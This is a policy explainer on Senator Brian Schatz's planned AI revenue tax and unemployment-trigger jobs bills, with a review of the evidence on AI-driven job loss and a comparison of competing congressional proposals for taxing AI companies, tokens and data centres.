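# Senator Schatz's Planned AI Tax and Jobs Bills

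## What Schatz's office announced and what has happened since

Early in 2026, the office of Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, announced that he was preparing two federal bills on artificial intelligence and employment. One would tax the revenues of AI companies and spend the money on retraining and public jobs. The other would require the federal government to prioritize employment whenever the unemployment rate stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. The bills are part of a wider debate in Congress over whether AI will put large numbers of people out of work, and who should pay if it does. As of early December 2026, only an outline of the bills is public.

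The outline comes from one short article, *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, which the Washington news outlet Axios published on 27 February 2026. The senator's office gave Axios the details as an exclusive and said he would introduce both bills "in the coming months".

The bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress had already introduced were mostly narrower. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effect on jobs. Their two main priorities were better data and support for training, but Schatz proposed a new tax, government jobs and an automatic rule tied to the unemployment rate. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had already proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" supported by revenue from AI companies, though the Tax Foundation,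 a centre-right think tank that opposes an AI excise tax, notes that his plan did not specify the tax.

### The tax and what it would pay for

Schatz's office described the tax as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI company revenues. That description contains most of what the public knows about the tax.

An excise tax is a tax on a particular kind of good, service or activity, rather than on income or profit in general. The Tax Foundation lists cigarettes, alcohol, gasoline, insurance premiums and betting as common examples.

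A progressive tax charges a higher rate on larger amounts. Schatz's office gave no figures, but as an invented example, the rate could be 1% on a company's first $1 billion of revenue and 3% on everything above that. A company with $500 million in revenue would then owe $5 million, or 1%. A company with $10 billion would owe $280 million, or 2.8%.

Non-deductible means that the company may not subtract the tax from its profit when it calculates its corporate income tax. The federal corporate rate is 21%, so a profitable company that could deduct a $100 million excise would save $21 million in income tax, and the excise would cost it a net $79 million. Without the deduction, it bears the full $100 million. The rule makes no difference for now to a company with no taxable profit, because it has no income tax to save.

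The tax would be on revenues, meaning what a company takes in before subtracting costs, so a company that was losing money would still owe it.

The tax would fall on companies that sell AI, not on employers that adopt it or lay people off. If an insurer replaced 400 claims clerks with a system rented from an AI company, the AI company would owe tax on the rent and the insurer would owe nothing. The AI company would owe the same tax if a hospital rented the system at the same price and kept all its staff. The plan would therefore raise money from the AI industry's growth, whatever happens to employment, and would give employers no direct reason to keep workers. The tax would affect employers only if AI companies raised their prices.

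A practical advantage of taxing sellers is that the tax authority would not have to work out which layoffs AI caused. But officials could face the same difficulty when spending the money, because they would have to decide who counts as a displaced worker, meaning someone who loses a job because it was eliminated, not because of their conduct. Schatz's office did not say whether AI would have to be the reason the job was eliminated.

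According to Axios, the tax would fund a retraining programme that includes a living stipend and health benefits. The health benefits are included because most working-age Americans get their insurance through an employer and can lose it along with the job. The bill would also subsidise state and local governments to employ displaced workers and require the federal government to retrain workers for jobs in its own agencies.

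Retraining alone does not guarantee anyone a job. The other two measures at least identify an employer, but as Axios describes them, neither guarantees a post or specifies how long one would last. Axios explicitly links the tax money to the retraining programme. The natural reading is that the money would also cover the state and local subsidies, but the wording is ambiguous, and Axios gives no separate source of funding for the training inside federal agencies.

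### The unemployment trigger

The second bill would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5% for two quarters. An automatic trigger like this takes effect without a new vote. As described, the bill contains no tax and no payment to anyone out of work.

The response would require grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers to prioritise the effects on employment in their decisions. Axios gives no examples, but a department that awards construction grants might have to favour the projects that hire the most people, or a regulator might have to weigh job losses before issuing a rule. How much either would change depends on the wording, which nobody outside the senator's office has seen.

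As described, the trigger isn't limited to unemployment caused by AI, so an ordinary recession could set it off. AI could also eliminate the jobs in a single occupation, or in a single city's offices, without setting it off if the overall unemployment rate stayed under 5.5%.

Axios wrote in the same article that AI could affect the workforce faster than Congress can agree on a response. This is the argument for making a rule in advance, because with a trigger already in law, Congress would not have to reach that agreement while unemployment was rising.

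Schatz told Axios in a statement that AI was already changing how people work and that it brought real risks of massive job losses, more surveillance at work and weaker bargaining power for workers. "We need to get ahead of it," he said. He wanted investment in training, stronger protections for workers, and AI's benefits shared more broadly so that they were "not concentrated just at the top".

Schatz presented mass job loss as a risk to prepare for, not as something that had already happened. The two bills cover only part of his list. Retraining and public jobs respond to job losses, and the tax would move some of the industry's income to other people. As described so far, neither bill deals with surveillance or does much for workers' bargaining power, although a stipend or the option of a public job could help a worker refuse a bad offer.

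### What the office did not disclose

The office released no bill text and named no cosponsors. The table compares what the office said about each part of the plan with what a reader would need to know to judge it.

| Part of the plan | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI companies | Progressive, non-deductible, charged on revenues | Rates; the revenue thresholds at which they apply; the definition of an AI company; expected revenue |
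| Retraining programme | Living stipend and health benefits | Number of places; size and length of the stipend; who qualifies; cost |
| State and local jobs | Subsidies to governments that employ displaced workers | Share of wages covered; duration; budget |
| Federal jobs | A duty to retrain workers for jobs within agencies | Which agencies; how many posts; whether trainees are sure of one |
| Unemployment trigger | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Which unemployment rate; whether the quarters must be consecutive; what ends the response |

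The largest gap is probably the lack of a definition of an AI company. A firm that only sells access to its own AI model would surely count. The status of a cloud provider that rents out the computers, a software company that has added a chatbot to an old product, or a bank that builds a model only for its own use is much less clear. The office also did not say whether the tax would apply to all of a company's revenue or only to the part it earns from AI. For a large technology company with an advertising or retail business, that choice could change the tax it owes many times over.

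Without a definition, a rate and a threshold, nobody can estimate how much the tax would raise or how many people that money could retrain or employ. Some rival plans are further along. Fortune (2026) described a bill to tax AI tokens, the small units of text or other data that companies often use to measure how much a model is used. The bill's rates would start at 2% and 3% and rise with unemployment.

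Coverage after the Axios article filled none of these gaps. Newsquawk's *US Senator Schatz is planning to introduce two AI labor bills*, a bulletin for financial traders, repeated the news and added a general remark about what it could mean for markets. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), a longer piece on the investors' site Stocktwits, credited Axios throughout and added other people's comments on AI and the economy.

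That second article does contain two small changes that a reader could mistake for new information. Kumaresan wrote that the trigger would operate when the "national" unemployment rate passed 5.5% for two "consecutive" quarters, but Axios used neither word. Both additions are sensible guesses, but they could change how the trigger works. For example, if the rate rose above 5.5% for one quarter, fell below it the next and then rose above it again, a rule that counted any two quarters would start the response, while a rule that required consecutive quarters would not yet do so.

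### Where the bills stand in December 2026

No introduced version of either bill has come to light as of early December 2026, nine months after the announcement.

The evidence for this is mostly that sources likely to mention the bills do not. Neither bill is among the six on GovAI's list, but that list closes on 15 March 2026, barely two weeks after the Axios article, so it shows only that Schatz did not act immediately. Later surveys are stronger evidence. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) discussed tax ideas from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, Representative Greg Casar and a Michigan state senator, Mallory McMorrow, but did not describe Schatz's excise tax. In August, NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI, including Wyden's proposal for a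 "low single-digit" tax on company revenues, and did not mention Schatz.

In October, Wyden also introduced a bill that would lengthen unemployment benefits when the unemployment rate is high. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) lists Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Warren as cosponsors, but not Schatz.

Schatz has most likely not introduced the AI tax bill. A new tax on the AI industry from a senior Democrat would have been news in the months before the midterm elections, when reporters were collecting such plans. The lack of coverage is not proof, because senators introduce many bills that no reporter covers, and the official register at Congress.gov is the authority on what they have filed. His office has given no public reason for a delay, but it may have seen little to gain from moving quickly. Roll Call reported in June that members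 had introduced dozens of AI bills in this Congress and that the proposals were not gaining much momentum.

In the meantime, Schatz worked on other AI legislation. *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation To Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (Senator Schatz's office, 2026) announced a bill against the president's order on state AI laws. *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (Senator Markey's office, 2026) announced two bills on automated management and workplace surveillance, which he had raised with Axios. *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Senator Warner's office, 2026) announced a bill on labelling AI-generated content. By the autumn he was concentrating on safety. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reported that he and two colleagues had tried to force a vote on a bill to create a federal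 AI safety board and require companies to share new models with the government before release.

Almost no time remains to enact the jobs bills in their original form. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if a bill has not become law by then, it lapses and its sponsor has to start over by reintroducing it. A bill that Schatz filed in December would last a few weeks at most. An outline does not lapse, so he can still change any part of the two bills and introduce them in the next Congress, where he will be majority whip, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026).

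## Establishing whether AI is costing people their jobs

Schatz's tax bill would fund help for displaced workers, so its drafters have to decide whether workers must show that they lost their jobs because of AI. That decision is harder because economists disagree about how many jobs AI has displaced. Studies up to late 2026 find no large fall in total employment. Several find that employers have hired fewer young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

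Total employment is still growing. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and the government raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000. In a national total, gains in some occupations can offset losses in others, so many researchers compare occupations that AI could change a lot with those it could barely affect.

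### Young workers and slower hiring

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how much of the work a large language model could do, and tracks employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

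Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 100 in 2022, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. The same calculation gave a 15% gap in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

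These young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment changed much less. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, similarly finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find work rather than because they lose jobs faster.

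Nationally, the main change so far seems to be in hiring, which fits poorly with a bill written around people who lose jobs. California may be an exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work led by Hyman that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees.

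### Could something else explain the gap?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and many technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were about to cut back. Either the higher rates or the cutbacks could have reduced junior hiring even if AI had no effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates or over-hiring explained the decline. In firms with records back to 2018, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the figure only to 17.8. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work. Leaving out computer occupations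 or technology firms also made little difference, which counts against the over-hiring explanation.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 17.9-point fall shrank to 9.1 points, and in their other sample the remaining fall was too small to distinguish from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

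The study has no separate control for tariffs. It does compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same firm, which removes any shock that hits the whole firm equally. Those results pointed the same way, but with varying precision. A tariff that led a manufacturer to stop hiring junior office staff while keeping its factory workers could still look like an effect of AI.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) objects that the decline began before ChatGPT was released. The payroll figures partly support this. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic boom. But that reversal was complete by late 2022, and the gap kept growing for more than three years afterward, long after a simple correction should have ended.

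The best evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing occupations by how people use it. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model's help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, with no similar fall where they mostly use AI as an aid. Interest rates would not obviously cause that difference.

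Even so, 19% is not a national count of jobs lost to AI. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the government's American Community Survey, and the survey estimate is compatible with no gap. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

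### Studies that find little change

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked instead at the whole labour market. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, they measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the jobs most at risk should shrink, but they found broad stability. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Lab still saw no major disruption across the economy.

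This approach does not separate AI's effects from those of other causes. Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI* (2025), which summarised the study, listed tariffs, immigration policy and the number of graduates as influences that might matter more. The study found no large shift, so it is unlikely that AI has already caused mass job losses, unless something else offset them. But the method could easily miss a firm that hires fewer juniors and keeps its senior staff, because the occupation as a whole would barely shrink.

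The two sets of results can therefore both be right. According to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), workers under 30 hold about a quarter of jobs, so a fall of roughly 8% in their employment reduces total employment by only about 2%.

The evidence on unemployment conflicts more directly. Kaymak found that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, but a 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found that it rose less. Part of the difficulty is that official figures assign unemployed people to their last occupation, so a graduate who never got a programming job is not counted as an unemployed programmer.

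Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoided that problem by following graduates instead of occupations. They compared unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people who had no degree. These comparisons remove the effects of anything that affected all graduates or all young people alike, including a general slowdown from interest rates or tariffs. They found no significant rise, even after including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This seriously challenges claims of a crisis among graduates, although a graduate who settled for work in a café would count as employed.

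### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a much larger figure of 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), published by Axios, reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have about 33.4 million if employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path.

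Only part of that gap is a decline in employment. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder is jobs that were never added, and the report attributes the gap to people not being hired rather than to layoffs. Some of the people who would have filled those jobs are presumably working elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure how many people are out of work.

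The estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. Suppose a group of industries had 30 million jobs at the end of 2019. After seven years, it would have 34.2 million jobs if growth averaged 1.9% a year, and 33.1 million if growth averaged 1.4%. That half-point difference changes the estimate of missing jobs by more than a million.

In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Burning Glass's own chief economist, Levanon, found a shortfall twice as large, about 3 million jobs, or 8%, by early 2026. The estimate extends the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019. That trend leaves out the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, which the 2005–2019 path includes. Levanon's group of industries also seems to be broader, since a shortfall of 3 million jobs, or 8%, implies an expected total of about 37 million.

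Neither calculation separates the effect of AI from other causes. The November report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible explanations for part of the gap. Levanon plays down over-hiring because the information sector, the one closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of the shortfall, and because the gap is still widening. That is a reasonable argument against a temporary correction, but it does not show that AI is responsible rather than another lasting change since 2019. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because these sectors began cutting jobs long before AI threatened wider losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

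Schatz can use the 1.5 million figure as a sign that office work has weakened, but not to set a budget for displaced workers.

### Proving that AI took one person's job

Even a perfect national estimate would not show who should get help. For example, an insurer with 400 claims clerks might receive 10% fewer claims in the same year that a new AI system lets each clerk handle 20% more than before. It would then need 300 clerks and lay off 100.

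Fewer claims alone would have reduced the staff from 400 to 360, so AI seems to account for the other 60 layoffs. AI alone would have reduced the staff to 333, so by that calculation it accounts for 67. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows which clerks lost their jobs to AI.

According to GovAI, one of the main open questions about the bills already before Congress is whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace. The table shows how four possible rules would treat the insurer, and how they would treat it if it instead laid off nobody but left 100 posts empty as clerks retired.

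| Rule | 100 clerks laid off | 100 posts left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Employer reports (AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act) | Insurer reports the number "substantially" due to AI | Insurer reports unfilled posts on the same test |
| Mass-layoff disclosure (AI Workforce PREPARE Act) | Insurer states whether AI was a factor | Insurer discloses nothing |
| Certification by petition | Officials accept or reject the clerks' claim | Nobody has a lost job to petition about |
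| No test of cause | All 100 qualify | Nobody qualifies |

**Employer reports.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Clarity Act in November 2025. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, covered employers would report every quarter how many layoffs, hires, retraining places and unfilled posts were substantially due to AI, and the Labor Department would publish the results. These employers would be major companies and federal agencies, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). The bill would not entitle workers to any assistance.

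Counting unfilled posts is a strength, given the evidence on hiring. But each employer would have to decide for itself what "substantially" means, so the insurer could defend reporting 60, 67 or all 100 layoffs. The Center for Data Innovation's *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion* (2025) argued that companies cannot tell which job losses AI directly caused and would report inconsistent figures.

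Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. Some may blame AI to make ordinary cuts look like modernisation, a practice known as AI washing, while others may avoid mentioning AI to protect their reputations. Outsiders can rarely check an employer's explanation. Fortune reported that Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026 as it pushed further into AI, but that the company attributed them to reducing bureaucracy. That explanation may well be true, but the announcement alone isn't enough to confirm it.

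Schatz's plan could make exaggeration more common if it relied on such reports. AI companies would pay the tax, so an employer that blamed AI would owe nothing extra, and its former staff could gain a stipend and health benefits.

**Surveys and disclosure.** Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the PREPARE Act in December 2025. The bill relies more on research. *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes new federal survey questions about AI at work, a research hub in the Labor Department, and voluntary data-sharing by companies. Employers would also have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

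Survey respondents would be less likely to exaggerate, because no benefit would depend on their answers. The answers could show which occupations are shrinking, and at a July hearing on the bill the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking them to firms' actual hiring and wages. But a sample of households or businesses cannot establish why a particular clerk lost a job. Companies that volunteer data may also differ from those that refuse. Under the disclosure rule, a company reports only whether AI was "a factor" in a layoff, so the insurer would answer yes whether AI accounted for 60 of the lost jobs or five.

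A third approach would let workers petition a government agency, which would investigate whether they had lost their jobs to AI and certify those who had. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition, worked this way. Employers would find it harder to mislead an independent investigator than to misreport on a form. But while imports leave customs records, there is no equivalent public record of the work an AI system does inside a firm. The investigator would need the employer's documents and would probably rely on its explanation of them.

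Sometimes the employer would not know either. A translation agency that had never bought an AI system might close because its clients had switched to chatbots. Freelancers would have no employer to investigate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Most of those affected would struggle to document work that clients stopped offering.

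A drafter could avoid individual investigations by presuming that AI was the cause whenever someone lost a job in a highly exposed occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) might supply an official list of these occupations. This would be quick, but exposure is a poor predictor of harm. In the payroll study, employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

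**The simplest rule is to help anyone who is laid off, whatever the cause.** State unemployment offices already decide whether people lost their jobs through no fault of their own, and GovAI expects a fuller response to need stronger unemployment insurance, among other steps. The insurer's clerks would all qualify, and nobody would gain by blaming AI. Schatz's trigger bill already takes this approach, since its 5.5% unemployment threshold applies regardless of why people are out of work.

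The drawback of helping everyone who is laid off is the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the tax raised $10 billion and employers laid off 4 million people, 200,000 of them because of AI. That would provide $50,000 per person if the money went only to those displaced by AI, but $2,500 if it went to everyone laid off. Congress would have to raise more, offer less, or limit places in some other way, such as by income or time out of work.

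Dropping the test would also not help people who were never hired. They have no layoff to report, and new graduates usually lack the past earnings needed to claim unemployment insurance. If the payroll evidence is right, AI has affected this group most.

For that reason, the length of a job search is probably a better test than the loss of a job. A rule could open retraining to anyone who had looked for work for, say, six months, whether or not they had worked before. It would include some people whose trouble finding work had nothing to do with AI, and miss those who took a worse job before the six months were up. But an agency could apply it without deciding what an employer would have done without AI.

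## Choosing which companies and what activity to tax

The drafters also have to decide who would pay for that help. So far, the plan is to tax the revenues of AI companies, which have not been defined. A loose definition would let companies avoid the tax by renaming products or moving sales, while a very broad one would tax businesses that have little to do with AI.

Other members of Congress have proposed different tax bases. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would identify companies by their AI receipts and make them pay in stock. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tax tokens or AI revenue, whichever produces the larger tax. Wyden, Warren and Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, would tax data centres, which house the computers that run AI models and other online services. Kelly would combine three taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists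 many more options, from a fee on chip exports to a surcharge on employers that displace workers.

The right base depends on what the tax is for. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers began debating which tax to choose before settling its purpose. Schatz's stated purpose is to pay for retraining and jobs, so his drafters need a base that grows with the industry and is hard to avoid. They could instead use the ordinary corporate income tax, which many economists consider more efficient than taxing something businesses use in production. Casar answered that objection in a New York Times interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, arguing that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI itself raises more as companies use more of it. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no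 federal corporate income tax.

### Which companies count

Several businesses earn money from the same AI product. Suppose a chip maker sells $100 of chips to a cloud provider, which rents computers containing them to a model developer for $150. The developer sells access to its model to a software firm for $200, and the firm builds the model into a product that it sells for $300.

If all four were AI companies and the rate were 3%, they would owe $3, $4.50, $6 and $9, a total of $22.50, or 7.5% of the final price. A single company that made its own chips, ran its own computers and built its own model and software would owe only the $9. A broad definition would therefore favour the largest companies over smaller ones that buy from suppliers, which fits poorly with Schatz's description of the tax as progressive.

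Sanders chose a broad definition. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate in June 2026, covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI businesses, which it defines as AI data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, advanced robotics, and AI services. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Sanders's bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the bill's definitions also cover chip makers and cloud providers.

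The repeated charge in the four-company example matters less for Sanders's tax because receipts determine which companies owe it, but not how much they owe. Each would owe a 50% stake in itself. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. For every share the company issued afterwards, including to employees, it would have to issue another to the Treasury.

Officials can count shares easily, and a company with no cash can still pay in shares. But trainees need cash for expenses such as rent. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year but would not require the fund to sell any shares. Unprofitable companies seldom pay dividends, so Schatz would need another source of money in the early years.

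The $200 million threshold also creates a cliff. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would give up half its ownership. A company could not stay under the threshold by splitting itself up, because the bill counts businesses under common control together, but it could still delay sales or license its model to an independent firm. A company that underpaid would owe a 60% stake instead of 50%, and one that failed to file would owe an extra $1 million.

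For AI services, Sanders's bill covers developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. The Treasury would adjust this threshold each year as training methods improve. The threshold spares small developers, but only the developer has full records of a training run. A developer could also train a very large model, use its answers to train a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one. The bill does not settle whether the larger model's training would count toward the threshold.

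Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August, is narrower. According to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill covers those who develop, modify or sell access to certain large "foundation" models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and many other products. It exempts some research and nonprofit uses, and doesn't seem to cover chip sales or plain computer rental.

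That is probably the better model for Schatz. A tax on selling access to AI would apply directly to developers and not to their suppliers. It could still tax the same service twice when a software firm resold a developer's model, but the drafters could let the firm deduct what it had paid for AI services on which the developer owed tax.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, economists writing for Brookings, would go further and tax only sales to final consumers. This would remove the double charge completely, but it would also exempt an insurer that rents an AI system to process claims, along with most other uses that could displace workers.

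### Revenue, tokens or kilobytes

Under Casar's bill, a company would owe the larger of two amounts each year. The first is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens that its models process. The second is 3% of what customers pay for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies. These rates would rise once the "U-4" unemployment rate passed 5%. U-4 is slightly broader than the headline rate, as it includes people who have stopped looking for work because they believe no job is available.

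The token calculation gives the larger tax whenever the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI revenue. This can happen when many people use a company's AI for free. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of AI services but processes tokens worth $2 billion because millions of people use its free chatbot. The tax would be $30 million based on revenue and $40 million based on tokens, so the company would pay $40 million.

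Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, disputes that a token is a usable unit. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that digital data can be divided and rearranged without limit, so officials could not identify one token. Developers do choose how to cut text into tokens, and a developer that doubled the length of its tokens would halve the count.

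This objection is much stronger against a fixed charge per token than against Casar's tax. If the same work took half as many tokens, each token would be worth about twice as much, and 2% of the total would barely change. Casar told the Times that he included the revenue calculation to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining tokens. His office also published an op-ed pointing out that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. An auditor could compare those usage records with invoices. Agreeing on a fair market value would be harder for free, discounted or internal use, which has no ordinary price.

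Tom Steyer, a former candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies a fixed fraction of a cent for each unit of data they process. Falling prices would quickly make a fixed charge too large relative to the price. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports the objection that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. For example, a tax of 10 cents per million tokens would be 1% of a $10 price. After one 200-fold fall, the price would be 5 cents and the tax would be twice that.

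In September Kelly set out his taxes in the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which has a similar weakness. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the act would tax the largest technology companies on their digital advertising revenue, on AI usage and on "excess profits". Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, notes that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of binary data.

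Kilobytes are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of how much AI a customer has bought. A ten-kilobyte unit holds about 1,700 words of plain English text, and a 5-megabyte image would be 500 units. If the tax counts the data that a model generates, as Roll Call's description suggests, the image would bear 500 times the tax of a 1,700-word legal memo, regardless of which was worth more or replaced more labour. A company could also lower its bill by compressing its files.

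The other two parts of Kelly's plan, taxes on advertising revenue and excess profits, would work better for some companies than others. Advertising revenue appears in ordinary accounts, so it is fairly easy to check, but most of it has no direct connection with AI. An excess profits tax requires a legal definition of a normal profit, and it would collect nothing from a developer that was still losing money.

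### Taxing data centres instead

A drafter could avoid defining AI products by taxing the data centers that run them, as Wyden's plan does. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* sets out a "low single-digit" tax on gross receipts, which are all the money a business takes in before subtracting costs. The operator would file the return, and is usually the company that runs the site and sells its services, even if another company owns the building.

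The white paper exempts internet infrastructure, small local operators that do not sell to the biggest cloud companies, and small corporate IT departments. It also reduces the tax for older equipment. In its example, a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20% reduction. The largest companies would get no such relief.

An operator that uses its own data centre has no sale to report. The staff therefore propose a minimum taxable amount, equal to the year's rent, wages and electricity plus part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, with a profit margin added. The operator would owe tax on this amount or its actual receipts, whichever was larger. The rule could apply to companies with more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, and to any site where a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services uses more than half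 the capacity.

In their Tax Foundation analysis, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object that plans like this add significant complexity. They have a point about the minimum, which requires officials to decide how much of a building's cost to assign to each year and what margin is normal. Without the minimum, though, the companies that built the most data centres for themselves could owe the least.

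Salinas's bill is far simpler. *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, 2026) describes a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. The tax also covers power that a site generates for itself, so a company could not avoid it by building its own gas turbines. Techstrong IT calculates that a 100-megawatt site running continuously would owe about $8.76 million a year. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. The money would go to housing, conservation, roads and other programmes rather than to displaced workers.

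Virginia already has a tax like this. The state has charged data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour since July 2026 and expects to raise up to $600 million a year, according to CalMatters (2026).

Electricity use is the simplest base to check, because officials can read it from a meter. But they can't tell from the meter whether the electricity was used to run an AI model, stream films or store a bank's records. The tax would also shrink relative to the industry as chips improved. Suppose a 100-megawatt site earns $1 billion a year from AI. Salinas's tax would take just under 0.9% of that. If better chips let the site earn $2 billion with the same electricity, the share would fall to just over 0.4%.

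Warren would also tax data centres' energy, but with a charge that grows with size. "The bigger the data center, the more they pay," she wrote in a Time op-ed quoted by the Miami Herald. She has not published rates. Companies could avoid the larger charge by dividing one large site into several small ones with separate owners. Sanders's definition of an AI data centre would partly prevent this, because it treats connected or adjacent sites under common control as one.

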